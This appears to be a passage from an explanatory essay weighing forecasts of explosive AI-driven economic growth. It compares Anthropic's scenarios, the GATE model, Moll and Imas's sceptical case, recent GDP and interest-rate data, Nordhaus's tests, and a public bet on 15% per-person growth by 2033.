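The extreme scenario is mainly a claim about how quickly AI use will grow. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could do about 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or roughly 1.4% of all work. Reaching 30% by the start of 2030 would take a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. The scenario leaves physical work to people, so it doesn't require robots. It also requires only slightly faster research, with growth in the stock of ideas rising from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. The model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't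 produce a singularity and probably understates research's contribution to growth.

In a lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark used the extreme scenario to say that American GDP could reach about $44 trillion by 2030. Asianet Newsable describes this as a rise of nearly 50% from $30.77 trillion, but it is closer to 44%. Part of the rise would happen without AI, since the model has GDP reaching about $33.5 trillion in that case. Clark also told the audience "the singularity is here", but he was talking about AI speeding up science, not about output.

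Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some economists who reviewed the model thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated effects that the data already show, and more than one thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technical progress.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities and use, then ran the answers through the model to estimate growth. The median estimate for 2030 was 5.3%, and a quarter of respondents gave answers that imply about 10% or more. Respondents weren't forecasting growth themselves, though, and many may expect AI to do a great deal at work without expecting the growth rates calculated from their answers.

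### Why GATE predicts so much more

In GATE, growth can pass 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Weak links do little to prevent this, partly because the default settings imply an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 in Anthropic's model. Potlogea and Ho report that even much tighter bottlenecks usually don't prevent a large acceleration in growth.

The simulation's result for investment matters more. The ideal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, because wages worldwide come to about $50 trillion a year and AI could earn much of that by doing the work. The Stargate project, one of the largest plans at the time, was for $500 billion. When Potlogea and Ho added uncertainty about how much AI can automate and let companies capture only part of the benefit, the ideal investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than anyone was spending.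 They couldn't determine the reason for the gap, and accept that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

GATE also describes its prediction of 23% growth in 2027 as extremely unlikely to be right. That judgement seems safe, since the IMF expects 3.4%. GATE is more useful for its conditional result that growth could reach 12% well before AI can do everything, but only if people invest far more than they have so far.

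### Moll and Imas's case for 4–5%

Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, but that it will affect GDP only after long delays.

They begin by asking how much richer people will be in 15 years. Doubling income in that time takes growth of only 4.7% a year, while growth of 16.6% would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and 100 times as rich in 30. They expect that most people who think about it this way will settle on a much lower growth rate than if asked for one directly.

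This is a good argument against decades of double-digit growth, but a weaker one against growth reaching 10% at all. If growth rose steadily from 2% today to 10% in 15 years, people would be only about 2.4 times as rich by then. Even doubling income in 15 years, with growth rising steadily from 2%, would require growth of about 7.5% by the end. Moll and Imas point out that a slow start means faster growth later, but this also puts their own baseline closer to double digits than it first appears.

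Next they show that a standard Solow model can produce explosive growth if machines replace workers. They argue that this requires five assumptions, all of which must hold:

- Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make.
- Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much economic value.
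- AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

The first two are the strongest part of the argument. Jones and Tonetti's simulations also show that the pace of automation matters more than almost any other factor. The second assumption fails if people spend their gains on goods that machines can't fully produce. Moll and Imas mention messy jobs, services that people value because a human provides them, and scarce physical inputs.

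The third assumption is that there is enough demand for what the economy produces. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* starts from the popular worry that workers who lose their wages can't buy what the machines make. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, total labour income in 2030 is almost the same as it would be without AI, and nearly all the extra income goes to the owners of capital. They would have to spend or invest it for the output to be sold. The model assumes that they do, because it leaves out shortfalls in demand.

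However, not all five assumptions need to hold. GATE produces double-digit growth without any rise in TFP, and Anthropic's extreme scenario does so with almost no help from faster research and no automation of physical work. So growth could pass 10% for a time even if the fifth assumption failed and the first held only for office work. Keeping it there would be harder, because the tasks still done by humans would increasingly limit output.

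A different argument for modest growth comes from history. Clancy (2026), in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?*, notes that British income per person grew 0.07% a year between 1252 and 1652 and 1.02% a year between 1850 and 1913, about 15 times as fast. But early growth varied so much from year to year that single years at ten times the average were fairly common. An acceleration today that was equally large relative to year-to-year variation would raise growth in rich countries to only about 2.8% a year. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects growth to rise tenfold simply because it did before. But it is weak evidence about what machines can do, since growth is steadier now for reasons unrelated to AI.

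People who expect faster growth mostly disagree with sceptics about the pace of adoption. In a discussion of 10% growth by 2035, a member of Epoch AI says that AI is spreading extraordinarily fast and that the expected roadblocks haven't appeared so far. In 2025, Potlogea and Ho argued that confident scepticism was hard to justify, because growth in the GATE model still accelerated after they built in many of the sceptics' objections. Neither point answers Moll and Imas's argument about spending, which applies even if firms adopt AI quickly.

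*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) traces the wider disagreement to what people expect AI to become, with high forecasts assuming AI that can do almost any intellectual task and low ones considering only recent models. This description of low forecasts fits Acemoglu's estimate but not Moll and Imas's. *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026) suggests that the two groups have different prior beliefs, which would explain why arguments about AI have changed so few minds.

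### Growth in 2026 and the data-centre boom

Output growth has not accelerated so far. The IMF expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, according to the Associated Press. The Business Times reports in *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* that Wall Street forecasters expect growth of 2.6% in 2026 and between 1.9% and 2.5% in 2027.

Much of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) cites a report that AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to American growth over the four quarters to September 2026. That is more than half of the total. The United States imports much of the equipment, and GDP excludes imports, so the figure overstates AI spending's contribution to American output if it counts imported chips.

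The AI investment boom also benefits its suppliers' economies. IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva said it could add 0.5 to 1 percentage point to growth in Asia's advanced economies, according to Khaleej Times' *IMF says AI investment keeps global growth around 3%* (2026). She credited AI investment with keeping world growth near 3% despite high energy prices.

A building boom adds to growth only while spending keeps rising. In an economy of about $31 trillion, a contribution of 1.39 points means companies spent roughly $430 billion more than in the previous year. If they spent the same amount the next year, the contribution would be zero, even with record numbers of data centres under construction. This is why the forecasters in The Business Times expect slower growth in 2027, when AI spending may rise more slowly. A fall in AI companies' share prices would reduce growth more, since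 wealthy households would also spend less.

It is harder to tell how much people gain from using AI. *AI and the global economy* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues) calls the effect on productivity potentially large but uncertain and uneven. Comparing growth in output with growth in the workforce gives a rough estimate of US productivity growth. According to e15, lower immigration is bringing growth in the American workforce close to zero in 2026, after an average of 0.7% a year since 2008. If so, nearly all of the 2.3–2.6% growth in GDP is growth in output per worker. That is good by recent standards, but it is close to the long-run rate of 2%, and some of it reflects the building boom.

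We can't tell from these figures which of Anthropic's scenarios is right, because all three start from the same point in mid-2026 and diverge mostly after 2027. Slow growth this year is therefore evidence against GATE's default settings, which projected that output would already be accelerating, but it is hardly any evidence against a surge around 2030.

### What GDP leaves out

Official statistics can both overstate and understate AI's contribution. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP immediately includes the huge sums spent on data centres, but that companies often record the cost of training models and refining data as a running expense. The models may therefore not count as new assets, although the data centres do.

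Free and very cheap services cause another problem, because GDP values things at the price people pay. Suppose a patient gets good advice from a free chatbot instead of paying a doctor $200. GDP falls by $200 unless the patient spends the money on something else, even though the patient is no worse off. GDP also mostly excludes work that people do for themselves with AI, such as planning a trip or fixing a tap.

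In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell suggests that statisticians could in principle correct GDP for free goods and household work. He sees a deeper problem in using GDP to compare possible futures. GDP tracks prosperity well if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they get. But people's tastes differ, the proportions change as they get richer, and inventions change what there is to buy. He argues that of two random versions of 2046, the one where GDP had grown more slowly would often be better.

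Slow GDP growth doesn't prove that AI is doing little for people, but the unmeasured benefits would have to be enormous to hide explosive growth. For true American growth to be 10% when the statistics show 2.5%, people would have to receive about $2.3 trillion of new unmeasured benefits in a year, or nearly $7,000 each, and a further, larger amount the next year. Unmeasured benefits also can't restart the feedback loop in the growth models, because benefits such as a patient's satisfaction with free advice can't be spent on more chips.

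### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus proposed looking for signs that would appear before GDP growth rises. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he reasoned that computing could make growth explode in two ways. On the demand side, people could replace ordinary goods with information goods, whose productivity improves quickly. On the supply side, computers and other capital could replace workers.

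An approaching growth explosion would show up in the data long before it happened. If it came from information goods taking over the economy, their share of spending would rise even as they got cheaper. If it came from capital replacing labour, capital's share of income would climb towards 100%, the capital stock would grow faster than output, and productivity growth would speed up. Nordhaus checked such predictions against mainly American data, and most of them failed. Capital's share of income and information equipment's share of the capital stock were both rising, but too slowly to suggest that a singularity was near.

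Newer figures give a similar result. In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose by only seven percentage points between 1950 and 2023. At that pace it would take about 600 years to reach 100%. The share of income that pays for computers has fallen since the internet boom, whereas the theory requires it to rise. The data-centre boom is some evidence for the theory, since it is adding information equipment much faster than the economy is growing, but heavy investment shows only that companies expect AI to be profitable.

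Capital's share of income should be a useful sign over the next few years. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, it rises by about 15 percentage points by 2030, twice as much as it rose in the previous seven decades. It rises by four points in the substantial scenario and by less than one in the modest scenario.

### What interest rates would do

Financial markets offer another early sign. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, and lenders demand a higher return for postponing their spending. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

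real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth of consumption per person

Here γ measures how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. If γ is 1 and impatience is 1% a year, the interest rate is 3% when people expect 2% growth and 16% when they expect 15%. The economist Basil Halperin argues that interest rates are therefore a leading indicator of explosive growth. When Empiricrafting interviewed him, one host was already convinced and the other still had doubts.

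Interest rates are far below 16%. The Business Times reports American mortgage rates of nearly 7% and forecasts of underlying inflation of around 2.5% for late 2027, so borrowers pay about 4.5% after inflation, including a margin above what the government pays. Lenders sure that incomes would soon grow by 15% a year wouldn't lend for decades at these rates. Rates have been rising, but persistent inflation and government debt are enough to explain the rise without AI.

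This is strong evidence that lenders aren't certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence about whether they think it possible. Suppose they see a 20% chance of ten years of 15% growth and an 80% chance of 2% growth. The same formula then gives a ten-year rate of about 4.6%, only 1.6 points above the rate without AI. The bond is most valuable to its owner if growth is slow, so its price depends mainly on that case. A difference of 1.6 points would be hard to separate from the effects of inflation and debt.

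The formula also shows a weakness in Anthropic's extreme scenario, where capital earns only 8.3% a year after depreciation while output grows by 15%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't yet link the return on capital to growth, and that doing so could raise the return substantially. With that link, investors would supply less capital at any given return, and output would probably grow more slowly than in the published scenario.

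AI companies behave differently from lenders. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* discusses an estimate of how large a boom would justify their investment plans, which is five percentage points in the moderate case. But it warns that the estimate depends on strong assumptions about market power, the odds of a boom and the cost of expanding quickly.

### A wager on 15% growth

Moll has also bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that he and four others agreed in August. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 and Moll's side staked $240,000.

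The rise is measured from the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The bet uses the government's published GDP figures, so benefits that GDP doesn't measure won't help MacAskill's side.

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. That figure isn't a consensus forecast, since MacAskill's side should think the chance is higher and Moll's side should think it's lower. MacAskill's side may need to be more confident than the 20% break-even point implies, because it would win in a world where people are much richer and an extra dollar matters less.

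The bet may have grown since August. In November, EconoTimes described stakes of $80,000 against $20,000, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson on Moll's. Hanson's growth modes imply that the economy could one day double in weeks, but he apparently doesn't expect that change to begin by 2033. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) also sides with Moll. An earlier wager, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, sets a higher bar but allows more time, requiring GWP or energy use to rise 30% above its previous peak by 2043.

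In Anthropic's extreme scenario, MacAskill's side would win the newer bet early, in 2030. The scenario's 15.4% growth rate is logarithmic and corresponds to a rise of 16.6% over the year, or about 16% per person, which is enough to win. In the substantial scenario, the economy would by then be growing more than twice as fast as usual, but at barely a third of the pace the bet requires.
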